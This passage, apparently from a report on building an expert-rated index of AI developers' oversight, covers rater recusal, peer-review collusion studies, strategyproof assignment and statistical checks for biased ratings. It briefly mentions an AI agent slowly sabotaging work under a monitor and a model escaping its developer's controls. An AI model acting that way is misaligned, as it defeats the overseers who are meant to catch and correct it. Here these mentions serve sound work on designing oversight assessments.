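This arrangement has a lower error than the capped mixed panel when *b* is above 0.86, and a lower error than exclusion until *b* reaches about 2. If raters absorb half the bias instead of a fifth, the error is 0.288 + 0.25*b*², which is worse than the mixed panel at every level of bias and worse than exclusion once *b* passes 0.80. Adding untied raters wouldn't reduce this bias, because they would all have heard the same slanted account. An informant's honest mistake would spread in the same way, becoming an error shared by all the raters instead of noise in one rater's score.

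How much raters absorb is as uncertain as *b* itself, but the host has some control over it. The host can ask informants factual questions in writing, such as who last halted a system and how long it took, and request a document or a second witness. It can remove general praise before passing on the answers. It can also have raters score before and after seeing the answers, which would show how much the informants changed their scores.

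Informants are most useful when the untied raters share a mistaken belief. METR's reviewers might have shared one about Anthropic's monitoring if they had read only the public report, and averaging more outsiders' scores would not have corrected it.

The arrangement exposes an insider to more risk than scoring does. An employee who gives a company 3 out of 10 reveals an opinion, while one who describes how its monitoring failed may break a confidentiality agreement. Some current staff might therefore serve as raters but not as informants. The host could instead ask the developer to authorise someone to answer factual questions. That person would risk less, but the developer would choose who answers.

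## Assigning companies to raters: employers, rivals and lessons from peer review

A host that lets experts with ties to AI developers score must still decide which companies each expert covers. Most panels use recusal, where a rater skips the company she has a tie to and scores the others. Recusal is easy to explain and keeps most of her scores. But in a ranking, a company also rises when its competitors fall, so a rater who skips her own employer could still help it by giving its competitors low scores.

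### How a recused rater can still help her employer

Suppose five raters score each of three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, on the 0-to-4 shutdown question. One of the raters scoring Birch and Cedar is an engineer at Alder.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores honestly | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| The engineer gives Birch 1 instead of 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Without recusal, she gives Alder 4 instead of 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

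Recusal stops her from raising Alder's score, but she can still lower Birch's. Taking two points off Birch helps Alder as much as adding two points to Alder would, because either change moves Alder from 0.2 points behind Birch to 0.2 points ahead.

Even an honest engineer who believes in her own team's way of monitoring AI systems will tend to find fault with a company that does it differently. Stock analysts showed a similar bias against their future employers' rivals.

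Recusal also gives developers a way to get rid of a harsh rater. A developer could offer to pay her well for a talk, and if she accepted, she would have to leave its panel because of the new tie. The host should ask raters to turn down new money from any developer they are scoring. If a developer gives money to a rater's university without her involvement, the host should consider the timing before deciding whether to remove her.

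### Experiments on scoring rivals

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, tested whether competition makes reviewers less fair. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes the design. The researchers had 144 people draw pictures on a computer and submit each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, the artist earned a fixed sum for each displayed picture, while in the competitive version the successful artists shared the reward.

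When the artists had to share rewards, some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with one another less. Judged by the ratings of 620 outsiders, the competitive version rejected many more good pictures, while the version with fixed rewards accepted more weak ones. Oversight raters might behave better, because the participants were not experts with a reputation to protect. But the participants were playing for small sums, and some oversight raters have far more at stake.

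*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) studied how people manipulate rankings and whether a statistical test can detect it. The researchers recruited 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University for a 20-player game. Each player had a value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others, and ranked those four. The game combined everyone's rankings into a final order. The researchers told the students to rank the others in whatever way would improve their own final place. The students played against honest computer players in the first four rounds and against one another in the fifth.

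At first, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, nearly all of them had learned to rank their closest rivals last and distant ones first. For example, a player with a value of 10 would rank players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12. A host that checked only whether a rater is harsh overall would miss this strategy, because the rater moves some competitors up and others down.

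The researchers' test checks whether people's rankings improve their own position more than chance would explain. It compares the real result with the results after randomly shuffling the players' identities, and it raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. One version also uses rankings from people with nothing at stake.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
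| Students who put close rivals last, of those with an identifiable strategy | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Manipulation detected, with impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Manipulation detected, without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test with impartial rankings seems to have done poorly in round 5 because of bad luck in who ranked whom, since it did much better when the researchers simulated that round with new random assignments. Without impartial rankings, the test was close to useless in every round, even though nearly everyone was manipulating.

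Because the students were following instructions, the experiment shows how people mark down rivals but not how often they would choose to. It also suggests that an index host shouldn't count on catching raters who do this afterwards. The test can only detect that a group is manipulating rankings, not which members are, and a panel of 15 that includes a handful of raters with ties offers even less data than the game did. The host's best source of impartial rankings is raters without ties, so it needs several of them for every company.

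### What machine learning conferences do

The large machine learning conferences have faced this problem for years because the people who review papers also submit them. ICML, one of the largest, expects submitters in 2026 to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and requires anyone who submits four or more papers to serve as a reviewer or in another role.

Conferences define conflicts of interest mostly by institution and personal connection. ICML hides a paper from reviewers who have declared the same institution as one of its authors within the past three years. Relatives, close friends, doctoral supervisors and their students, and collaborators from the past three years also count as conflicts. Under NeurIPS's *main track handbook 2026*, every co-author of an original research article from the past three years counts, but co-authors of opinion pieces do not. Both conferences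 let people reveal a sensitive conflict to the organisers alone, a practice an index host could copy. ICML may reject all of an author's papers if she declares a false conflict to influence who reviews them.

These definitions would leave a small panel with few eligible raters. A conference with thousands of reviewers can easily replace one who has written a paper with the author. If nine of an index's 15 raters had recently written papers with staff at Google DeepMind, only six would be left to fill five places. A host might count close or repeated collaboration as a tie, but not one shared paper with 40 authors.

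Conflict rules also don't stop reviewers from scoring a competitor's paper, though they keep them away from friends' papers, and they don't prevent reviewers from making deals. At many conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, report that some have bid strategically to get particular papers. Some authors have also formed collusion rings, whose members give one another good reviews.

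Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences to see when rings of colluding reviewers succeed. When the conference assigned papers at random among 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got only 0.24 per cent of its papers accepted through collusion, because its members rarely received one another's papers. When the conference granted 30 per cent of the members' bids for one another's papers, the ring got 71 per cent accepted through collusion. An index host should therefore not let raters choose which companies they rate.

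The simulations also covered sabotage, in which reviewers mark down competitors. For the same number of dishonest reviews, sabotage changed far fewer acceptances than collusion did, but it weakened the link between scores and quality. Sabotage gains a reviewer little at a large conference, because the place she frees usually goes to someone else. It could gain a rater more in an index of nine companies, where she can see which competitor ranks just above her own company.

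Secrecy about who reviews what can also fail suddenly. The International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR (2026), describes a leak during its 2026 review process that exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewers) for a large share of its papers. The organisers immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. Because the organisers still had the earlier scores, they could restore every score to its value before the discussion phase. They also stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs.

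### Splitting the companies into two lists

Computer scientists have designed assignment schemes that remove the benefit of marking down rivals. A scheme is strategyproof if no rater can change the standing of anything she has a stake in, whatever scores she gives. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, studied groups that choose some of their own members, such as a committee, by voting for one another. Their scheme, called random partition, has three steps:

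1. Put each member into one of two or more groups at random.
2. Ignore all votes between members of the same group.
3. Choose roughly equal numbers from each group, taking those with the most votes from the other groups.

A member's vote can affect only who wins in other groups, so she gains nothing by withholding it from a rival. However, the scheme discards some votes, so it can miss the most popular candidates. In one example with six members and two places, it picks two people with four votes between them, although another pair has five. With two groups, the winners are guaranteed an average of at least a quarter as many votes as the best possible choice. With more groups and many places to fill, the loss shrinks towards zero.

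The scheme protects against members acting alone, but two members in different groups can still agree to vote for each other. Alon and colleagues proved that any scheme able to withstand even pairs of colluding members can do little better, in the worst case, than choosing winners at random.

A conference is more complicated, because one reviewer may have written several papers and one paper may have several authors. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) adapted the partition to this case. The organisers link each reviewer to every paper she has a conflict with, then sort the resulting clusters into two halves of similar size, so that no link crosses between the halves. Reviewers in each half review only papers from the other half. The organisers rank the papers in each half separately and interleave the two rankings in a pattern they fixed in advance.

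No reviewer can then move her own papers up or down. If every reviewer who compared two sets of papers agrees on which set is better, the final ranking also places that set higher. But papers go to less suitable reviewers. When Xu and colleagues tried the scheme on the 911 papers submitted to ICLR in 2018, the average match between reviewers' expertise and their papers fell by about 11 per cent. The fixed pattern also means that no reviewer's opinion decides how a paper in one half ranks against a paper in the other. The resulting errors are small relative to the length of the list when there are hundreds of papers, because chance spreads the good ones fairly evenly between the halves, but they can be large with only nine companies.

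### Nine developers and four tied raters

Suppose a host recruits 15 raters to rate nine developers, A to I. Eleven raters have no ties, and the other four each have a tie to a different developer, A, B, C or D. Each rater scores three developers, and each developer is scored by five raters.

The host puts developers A, B, E, F and G on one list and C, D, H and I on a second. Raters tied to A or B score only the second list, and raters tied to C or D score only the first. Raters without ties, numbered 1 to 11, have no stake in the result and can score both lists.

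| Developer | List | Untied raters | Tied raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The one tied to C |
| B | A's | 4, 5, 6, 7 | The one tied to D |
| E | A's | 1, 6, 8, 10 | The one tied to C |
| F | A's | 2, 7, 11 | Those tied to C and D |
| G | A's | 3, 5, 9, 11 | The one tied to D |
| C | C's | 1, 5, 8, 9 | The one tied to A |
| D | C's | 2, 6, 9, 10 | The one tied to B |
| H | C's | 3, 7, 10 | Those tied to A and B |
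| I | C's | 4, 8, 11 | Those tied to A and B |

The host ranks each list separately and then has to merge them. Under the fixed pattern that Xu and colleagues use, A's list would take places 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the five best developers were all on that list, the fifth best would come last and the sixth best would come second.

A better way to merge the lists is for the host to first rank all nine developers by the untied raters' scores alone. If the developers on A's list come 1st, 2nd, 5th, 6th and 8th, the host reserves those five places for that list and fills them in the order given by all of the list's raters, tied and untied. The rater tied to A cannot affect which places the list gets or how its members rank. If she gives C a 0, C may swap places with D, but A stays where it is.

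This protects each developer's place but not the gaps between published scores. Marking C down would still make A look better to anyone who compares the averages. A host that publishes scores across both lists should therefore base them only on the untied raters' scores.

The scheme also gives up much of what makes tied experts worth recruiting. The rater tied to A may know better than anyone else on the panel whether A would switch off a profitable product, but she scores C, H and I instead. Her experience of how a developer works should help her judge them, though less than it would help her judge A. The more complicated procedure adds 12 scores to the 33 from untied raters, but the host can use those 12 only to rank developers within each list.

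### Stakes that cross the lists

The guarantee assumes that a rater cares only about her own developer's rank, which may be true of a former employee who is proud of her old team. A shareholder also has a stake in how competitors rank. If the rater tied to A owns $2 million of its shares and C is A's main competitor, she gains when C drops from third to ninth and customers leave it for A, even though A's rank hasn't changed.

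To remove this incentive, the host would have to treat a stake in A as a stake in all nine developers. A rater with shares in A could then score none of them, so the host would in effect be excluding shareholders. Splitting the lists therefore suits ties such as past employment or friendship better than large shareholdings.

Some raters have stakes in companies on both lists. For example, a rater might own a technology fund that holds shares in A and C, which gives the rater a reason to favour both companies over the other seven. The host could put A and C on the same list. But if a second rater has ties to C and D, and a third to D and B, then all four developers have to go on one list, and the tied raters can score only the other five. If one developer bought a stake in another, everyone who owns the buyer's shares would also have ties to both companies.

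Dropping the rater who connects the lists is often simpler. Xu and colleagues found the same at ICLR 2017, where authorship linked 133 of the 489 papers into one cluster. Removing the 50 best-connected authors from the pool of 1,417 possible reviewers cut the largest cluster to 18 papers. For holdings in broad stock-market funds, the host can apply its usual minimum value.

### Simpler options

**Random assignment.** Assigning raters at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, stops raters from choosing their companies and developers from choosing their raters. It doesn't protect a small panel from ties. If the host draws five of the 15 raters at random for a developer, the chance of getting at least one of the four tied raters is

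1 − (11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 0.85.

In about 8 per cent of draws, at least three of the five raters have ties. With nine developers, this would affect an average of 0.7 per round, before any recusals.

The host can keep tied raters from forming a majority on a five-person panel by requiring at least three untied raters for every developer and drawing at random within that limit. This works especially well if the host uses the median (the middle score) instead of the average, because the median then stays within the range of the untied scores. If the untied raters give 2, 3 and 3 and two tied raters both give 0, the average is 1.6 but the median is 2. Dropping only the highest and lowest scores is a weaker protection. In simulations by Li and colleagues, it removed 31 per cent of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers.

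If the host grades each developer against a fixed description instead of ranking them, lowering Birch's grade doesn't improve Alder's position. The art experiment supports grading, because reviewers were fairer when one artist's success didn't reduce another's reward. Readers will still make their own rankings if the host publishes decimals, as the Future of Life Institute does, but broad grades give them fewer differences to rank by. A rater who owns shares in one developer still benefits when a competitor gets an F, but she can no longer put her own company ahead by taking half a point off the competitor's score.

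The host can ask tied experts about techniques without naming a company, and have untied raters judge the companies. For example, it might ask, "If a monitoring model sees an AI agent's commands but not its reasoning, how likely is it to catch slow sabotage?" The untied raters then use the answers when they score developers that monitor their agents this way. Experts may recognise whose method it is, particularly if only one developer uses it, so the host should ask about several variants, including some that nobody uses. This option makes good use of the experts' technical skill but helps little with the shutdown question, which requires inside access.

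For most hosts, using broad grades and requiring at least three raters with no ties to developers would achieve more than splitting the developers into lists, with much less effort. The split is worth considering when the host has to publish a ranking and its raters have only a few ties, mostly non-financial and to different developers.

### Signs that an assignment has failed

Raters drop out or acquire new ties during a round, so a developer that began with three untied raters may end up with two. The host should keep two or three untied reserves and assign them itself. It should also recheck the lists whenever a rater updates her disclosure form or one developer invests in another.

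A request to swap companies is also a warning sign, because a rater who asks for a particular developer may have the same motive as a reviewer who bids for a friend's paper. The host should refuse the request unless the rater declares a tie that requires recusal. If a developer contacts raters about its score, it has probably learned who they are. The host can then restore the ratings from dated copies saved before the contact, as ICLR did.

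After scoring, the host can remove one rater at a time and recalculate the ranking. If removing a single rater with ties to a developer makes two developers change places, the host should report those two as level. It should also compare the scores each such rater gives her own developer's closest competitors with those she gives its distant ones, because the students in the ranking game learned to push down only those nearest to them. Each rater gives only three scores per round, so the host will need several rounds to tell such a pattern from chance.

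## Checking the collected ratings for slant

A rater who gives three companies a 1 may have rated three bad companies, or she may be strict. An index host can't tell which from her scores alone, but comparing them with other raters' scores for the same companies can help. V-Dem has refined this kind of comparison for years, and the host can borrow much of its method. The method works well for raters who are stricter or more careless than others, but much less well for raters who favour one company.

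### V-Dem's measurement model

V-Dem does not simply average its experts' answers. An average can mislead when experts differ in reliability or in how they use the scale, as Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) argue in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out the alternative, which comes from educational testing. Applied to AI oversight, it would rest on three assumptions:

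1. Each developer has a true level of oversight that nobody can observe directly.
2. Each rater perceives that level with some random error, which is larger for some raters than for others.
3. Each rater has her own thresholds for turning what she perceives into an answer. One rater's "probably" may be another's "sometimes".

For one rater and one developer, the chance of a particular answer on the 0-to-4 shutdown question is then

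Pr(*y* = *k*) = F((*τ*ₖ₊₁ − *z*) / *σ*) − F((*τ*ₖ − *z*) / *σ*).

Here *y* is the rater's answer and *k* is any of the five possible answers. The developer's true level, *z*, is the same for every rater, but each rater has her own thresholds *τ* and typical error *σ*. She answers *k* when the level she perceives lies between *τ*ₖ and *τ*ₖ₊₁, so *τ*₃ is her boundary between a 2 and a 3. The lowest threshold, *τ*₀, is minus infinity and the highest, *τ*₅, is plus infinity, so that every perceived level leads to an answer. F is the cumulative normal distribution, so F(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

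Suppose a developer's true level is 0.8 on a hidden scale where the average is 0, and two raters each have a typical error of 0.5. The lenient rater's boundaries for a 2, a 3 and a 4 are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The strict rater's boundaries are each 0.5 higher.

| | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 27% | 64% |
| Strict rater | 60% | 34% |

The two raters see the same company equally clearly, yet they will usually give it different scores.

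The computer estimates the levels, thresholds and errors together. It starts with an average of the answers, weighted by the raters' stated confidence, and searches for combinations that would make the collected answers likely. If a rater scores below her colleagues on case after case, high thresholds are the best explanation. If she scores above them on some cases and below them on others without any pattern, a large random error is a better explanation, and her answers get less weight. V-Dem keeps 1,800 plausible combinations for each question and publishes the middle value for each country with a range that shows the uncertainty.

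A small panel provides little data for this method. In the running example, 15 raters each cover three developers, which yields 45 answers to the shutdown question. From these, the model would have to estimate 84 unknowns, made up of four thresholds and one error for each rater, plus nine true levels. V-Dem is also short of data, so it assumes that the thresholds of experts on the same country are fairly close together. An index host could simplify the model further by estimating one leniency figure per rater instead of four thresholds.

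### Shared cases and invented ones

The model can compare two raters' thresholds only if something links their scores. About 600 of V-Dem's experts, or 12 per cent, have scored more than one country over a long period, and these bridge coders cover 2.5 countries each on average. Coppedge and colleagues report that these are still too few to make scores fully comparable between countries. An oversight panel would have denser links, since every rater scores several companies. But if each rater covers three of the nine companies, chosen at random, two raters share only one on average.

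Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, add more links between experts. V-Dem has used them since its 2015–16 round. They omit country names and dates, so an expert on Peru and an expert on Norway can score the same one. Pemstein and colleagues explain that V-Dem tries to write each vignette to fall near the boundary between two answers. The project would learn almost nothing about anyone's thresholds from a case that everyone scores 0. Participation is voluntary, though response rates among returning experts have often approached 80 per cent.

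A vignette for the shutdown question might sit between a 2 and a 3:

> In the past two years, a company's safety staff have asked managers three times to switch off a product. Twice they had clear evidence of serious harm, and managers agreed within a day. The third time, engineers disputed the evidence, and the product brought in a quarter of the company's revenue. Managers kept it running for three weeks and then switched off the feature that had caused the concern.

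Suppose Ana gives this invented company a 2 and Ben gives it a 3, and each then gives a real developer the same score they gave the invented company. Their raw scores differ, but both think the developer is about as good as the invented company, so the model can treat them as roughly in agreement. Six vignettes would add 90 answers to the panel's 45 and take each rater perhaps an hour.

### What the model misses

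Suppose a third rater, Cleo, gives the vignette a 2 and the real developer a 3. She may know something good about the developer, or she may own its shares. The vignette can't separate these explanations, because it measures only how she uses the scale when she has nothing at stake.

Pemstein and colleagues write that their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differing thresholds, and they note that a rater may apply one set of thresholds to one country and another set to a second. Company ties would produce the same pattern across developers. A rater who understood the method could also exploit the model by scoring the vignettes harshly, since it would then classify her as strict and adjust her score for the real developer upward.

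The model partly protects against a lone biased rater. If she favours one company, her answers will look erratic beside her colleagues', and the model will give them less weight. But when most raters share the bias, this weighting works against the host. On a panel with ten tied raters and five untied ones, the tied raters set the pattern, and an untied rater who dissents may look unreliable.

A leaning that every rater shares can be impossible to detect with the model. If *z* and all the thresholds rise by the same amount, the differences *τ* − *z* stay the same, and so does the chance of every answer. The collected answers are therefore equally consistent with all the companies being good and with all the raters being lenient. Vignettes written to represent known levels can help if the raters are lenient about everything, but not if they judge invented companies fairly and real ones generously.

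### Which raters score differently

After its experts finish scoring, V-Dem asks them about their sex, age, education, employment, country of origin and views about democracy, which lets it test whether any of these predict their ratings. Coppedge and colleagues found that only country of origin was consistently associated with the ratings. Experts rated their own country more harshly than foreigners did.

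Company insiders may not be harsher in the same way, although METR's reviewers did think less of Anthropic's monitoring once they had seen more of it. A citizen lives with the effects of a corrupt court and gains nothing when a foreign index praises it, while an engineer with shares gains when her employer scores well. V-Dem also excludes people close to governments, so its test provides little evidence about how such people would rate. The finding doesn't show whether domestic or foreign experts are right. It does show that a rater's relation to the case can matter even when age, sex and education make no consistent difference, so a host should test for it.

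Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), in *What makes experts reliable?*, studied reliability instead of harshness, using six of V-Dem's questions. Experts who varied their scores more tended to be more reliable on all six questions, and confident experts were more reliable on most of them. Experts who made a basic mistake, such as calling North Korea democratic or Sweden undemocratic, tended to be less reliable. Gender and type of employer hardly mattered.

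An index host could use these results when it recruits, for instance by including a few cases with obvious answers and asking why a rater gave every company a 2. It should not treat a high reliability figure as proof of accuracy. An expert counts as reliable in this model if their ratings differ little from the others' after adjusting for differences in thresholds, so raters who share a mistake can all look reliable.

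### The dispute over pessimistic experts

Political scientists have debated whether shared bias has distorted measures of democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng noticed that scores based on expert judgment had declined modestly over the previous decade, while countable facts had changed little. For example, governing parties lost elections about as often as before, and leaders did not evade term limits more often. One possible explanation was that experts had become more pessimistic. News coverage of threats to democracy had grown, and experts who read the same alarming stories might all have started to give countries lower scores.

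In Little and Meng's formal model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias. If the actual level of democracy stays the same and every expert becomes 0.2 points more pessimistic, the index falls by 0.2. V-Dem's model would not remove that fall, because it treats each expert's standards as constant over time. Little and Meng did not rule out the other explanation, that leaders had turned to subtler abuses that experts notice but simple counts don't capture.

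V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They conceded that if all of a country's experts became stricter together for some years, the model probably could not adjust, but they doubted that this had happened and offered several indirect tests. If experts in general had become gloomier, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Gloomier experts might also have lowered their old scores, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed any old score since 2019 on the questions behind V-Dem's main index, and those changes did not lean towards pessimism.

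The test based on old scores is weaker than it looks, because experts who seldom revise their earlier scores could rate the present more harshly and leave the old scores unchanged. The uneven pattern across countries is better evidence against a uniform bias, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects some countries more than others, such as those that get the most press coverage.

In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Helmke, Rau and several co-authors examined 19 rounds of surveys of academics and the public about American democracy. They did not find the signs of bias they were looking for, but acknowledged that they could not directly test the hypothesis that experts are biased.

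The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on V-Dem's own experts. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of them, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before questions about their own country, and the rest answered in the reverse order. If pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how experts judge their own country, those who answered the world question first should have been more negative about their country's democracy.

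| Average answer, from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the expert's country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in the expert's country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants, but had no clear effect on their view of their own country's democracy. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep their views of global democracy from affecting their judgment of a subject they know well. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the range still allows for a drop of 0.11 in experts' ratings of their own country, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than ten years of bad news, especially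 on experts who nearly all believe that news already.

In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng welcomed the tests that had appeared by then but pointed out that none directly tested for the bias they had proposed. They compared the problem to statistical studies that control for many factors but may still omit the one that matters.

The evidence so far makes a large shared bias in democracy scores less likely, but it is less reassuring for the host of an AI oversight index. V-Dem's experts are spread over more than 180 countries, so a story that sways experts on Brazil may not reach experts on Mongolia. Raters of AI oversight would read the same few newsletters about the same nine companies, so a dramatic resignation at one developer could shift every score on the panel in a week.

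### Testing for a gap between tied and untied raters

A host can at least check whether tied raters score differently from untied ones. Take the earlier panel of five untied raters, whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and ten tied raters with a standard deviation of 0.9. For one company, the gap between the two groups' averages has a standard error of

√(1.5²/5 + 0.9²/10) = √0.531 ≈ 0.73.

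Chance would produce a gap of more than 1.4 points, about two standard errors, in one test out of 20. If the tied raters were 0.65 points too generous, a test on one company would detect the slant only about 14 per cent of the time.

If all 15 raters score all nine companies and the errors are independent across companies, averaging the nine gaps cuts the standard error to a third, or 0.24. The test would then detect a bias of 0.65 about three times in four.

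That second figure is too hopeful, because people who are lenient about one company tend to be lenient about the next. If the five untied raters happen to include two severe people, those two will pull down the untied average for every company, and adding companies won't cancel the effect. Let *p* be the share of the raters' error variance that comes from such lasting leniency. Over nine companies, the standard error is

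√(0.531 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/9)).

| Share of error variance that lasts | Standard error over nine companies | Gap needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| All | 0.73 | 1.4 |

The host can avoid guessing *p* by averaging each rater's ratings over the nine companies and comparing the five untied raters' averages with the ten tied raters' averages. The comparison then uses 15 observations, one per rater, instead of 135. Vignettes also help because they measure lasting leniency and let the host subtract some of it.

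Testing each company separately makes a false alarm more likely. If each of nine independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. To lower this to about 5 per cent, the host would have to ignore gaps below 2 points for any single company, and few biases are that large.

If a rater scores her own developer as well as others, the host can check whether she favors her own more than raters without ties do. Suppose she gives her own developer a 7 and the other eight an average of 5, while raters without ties give that developer 5.5 and the others 5. She favors her developer by 1.5 points more than they do. General leniency doesn't affect this comparison, since it would raise all her scores equally. But the standard error for a single rater is about 1.2 points, so a host needs to pool several such raters before it can conclude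 anything.

Even a large and certain gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings doesn't show whether the insiders are biased or the outsiders have missed something. To tell which, the host has to control what the raters know.

### Stronger checks

**Swapping the names.** The host can give raters the same evidence under different company names. It writes 12 short files about monitoring and shutdowns, and asks each tied rater to suppose that her own developer did what six of them describe and a rival did what the other six describe. It assigns the names at random, so that each file is attributed to the rater's own developer as often as to a rival. A file should get the same score whichever name it carries.

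This check needs few people because it compares each rater with herself. If the random error is 0.9 points per file, the difference between a rater's two sets of six has a standard error of 0.52. Averaging over ten raters with ties to developers reduces that to 0.16. The host could therefore detect a preference of half a point, which the test on real scores would usually miss.

Telling raters that the files are hypothetical avoids deceiving them, but it may also make them more guarded. Some effect of the name could also be legitimate, since a rater who knows that her developer usually follows its policies may read a vague sentence more charitably under its name. The host should tell raters to use only what the file contains. It should also run the same check on raters without ties to developers, who may still favour or dislike particular ones.

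**Scoring the same file a year later.** To detect the kind of drift that Little and Meng describe, the host can keep last year's evidence file unchanged and ask this year's raters to score some of it again. If the same evidence got a 6 last year and gets a 5 now, the raters' standards have changed. The raters need to ignore anything that has come out since last year, which is hard after major news. In a related practice, V-Dem asks new experts to score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

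A host could have a second panel score a random fifth of its cases, just as independent engineers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The second panel should not see the first panel's scores. Two honest panels, each with five raters without ties to AI developers, would typically differ by almost a point on a single company by chance, so only the average difference over many cases means much. A second panel drawn from the same professional circle would probably share the first panel's assumptions. Safety inspectors from aviation or nuclear power would know less about AI but would bring different assumptions, and they have experience judging whether a written procedure would be followed under commercial pressure.

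A host can score raters' predictions about real events, even though it can't score their judgments about whether a company would switch off a product in a situation that never arises. It might ask each rater how likely it is that a developer will admit within a year that one of its models escaped its controls. A rater who says 80 per cent gets a squared error of 0.04 if this happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After several years and many such questions, the host could see whether raters with ties to a developer had been too optimistic about it.

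Little and Meng similarly suggest asking experts to collect more countable facts, such as the share of a country's media that the state owns. For AI developers, these might include the number of shutdown drills and how long each one took. But counting has its own biases. Knutsen and colleagues point out that a country's name is easy to check, but scoring countries by whether they call themselves "democratic" would give North Korea too high a score. A company that knew the host counted drills could hold many easy ones. A developer that reports its failures would also look worse than one that hides them.

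The host can publish each developer's score both with and without the raters who have ties to developers. Readers who distrust insiders could use the score without them, and everyone could see how much including them changes the results. If no company's score moved by more than 0.2, ties would be a much weaker objection to that round's ratings. The comparison would not reveal a bias that tied and untied raters share.

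On a small panel, the two versions together can reveal individual scores. Suppose five raters give a developer an average of 3.0 on the 0-to-4 question, and the average without the two tied raters is 2.67. The five scores add up to 15 and the three untied scores to 8, so the tied raters' scores add up to 7 and must be a 3 and a 4. The earlier minimum of three raters per category should therefore apply here too.

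### What happens when a check fails

The host should publish its rule for handling slanted ratings before anyone scores, much as Marquardt and colleagues registered most of their analyses of V-Dem's experts in advance. If it decides after seeing the results, it can always find a reason to keep the scores it likes. A host that worries about AI, for example, may discard generous scores from insiders more readily than it questions harsh ones from outsiders.

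The rule below applies to a 15-person panel rating on a 0-to-10 scale. The gap is the difference between the tied raters' average and the untied raters' average across all nine companies.

| Result | What the host does |
|---|---|
| The gap is under 1.3 points in either direction | Publishes the combined score, with the untied version beside it |
| The gap is 1.3 points or more, and swapping names moves tied raters' scores by at least 0.5 in the same direction | Bases that round's scores on untied raters only |
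| The gap is 1.3 points or more, but swapping names has a smaller effect or none | Publishes the two averages without combining them, asks tied raters what facts they relied on, and sends those facts to a second panel |
| Last year's files get scores that differ by 0.5 or more on average | Publishes the new scores but makes no claim about change since last year |

The 1.3-point threshold comes from the earlier example, where excluding tied raters became more accurate than using a capped mixed panel once bias exceeded that level. If half of the error variance persists from company to company, an unbiased panel would exceed the threshold in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds, a panel with a bias of 1 point in about 29 per cent, and one with a bias of 2 points in about 90 per cent. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the raters are unbiased, so the host should print the untied version even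 when the panel passes.

The rule applies to groups, because three scores per round are too few to show that one person's ratings are slanted. V-Dem requires very strong evidence before it removes an individual. Each year it compares experts' new scores with their own past habits and with their colleagues' answers, and looks for patterns such as the same number entered for question after question. Its managers then check whether events in the country could explain the pattern. Coppedge and colleagues report that in ten years the project has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of some 5,000 experts. V-Dem keeps the original answers of those it removed, and an index host should do the same, so that an outsider can later check whether the people it dropped had anything in common besides bad scoring.
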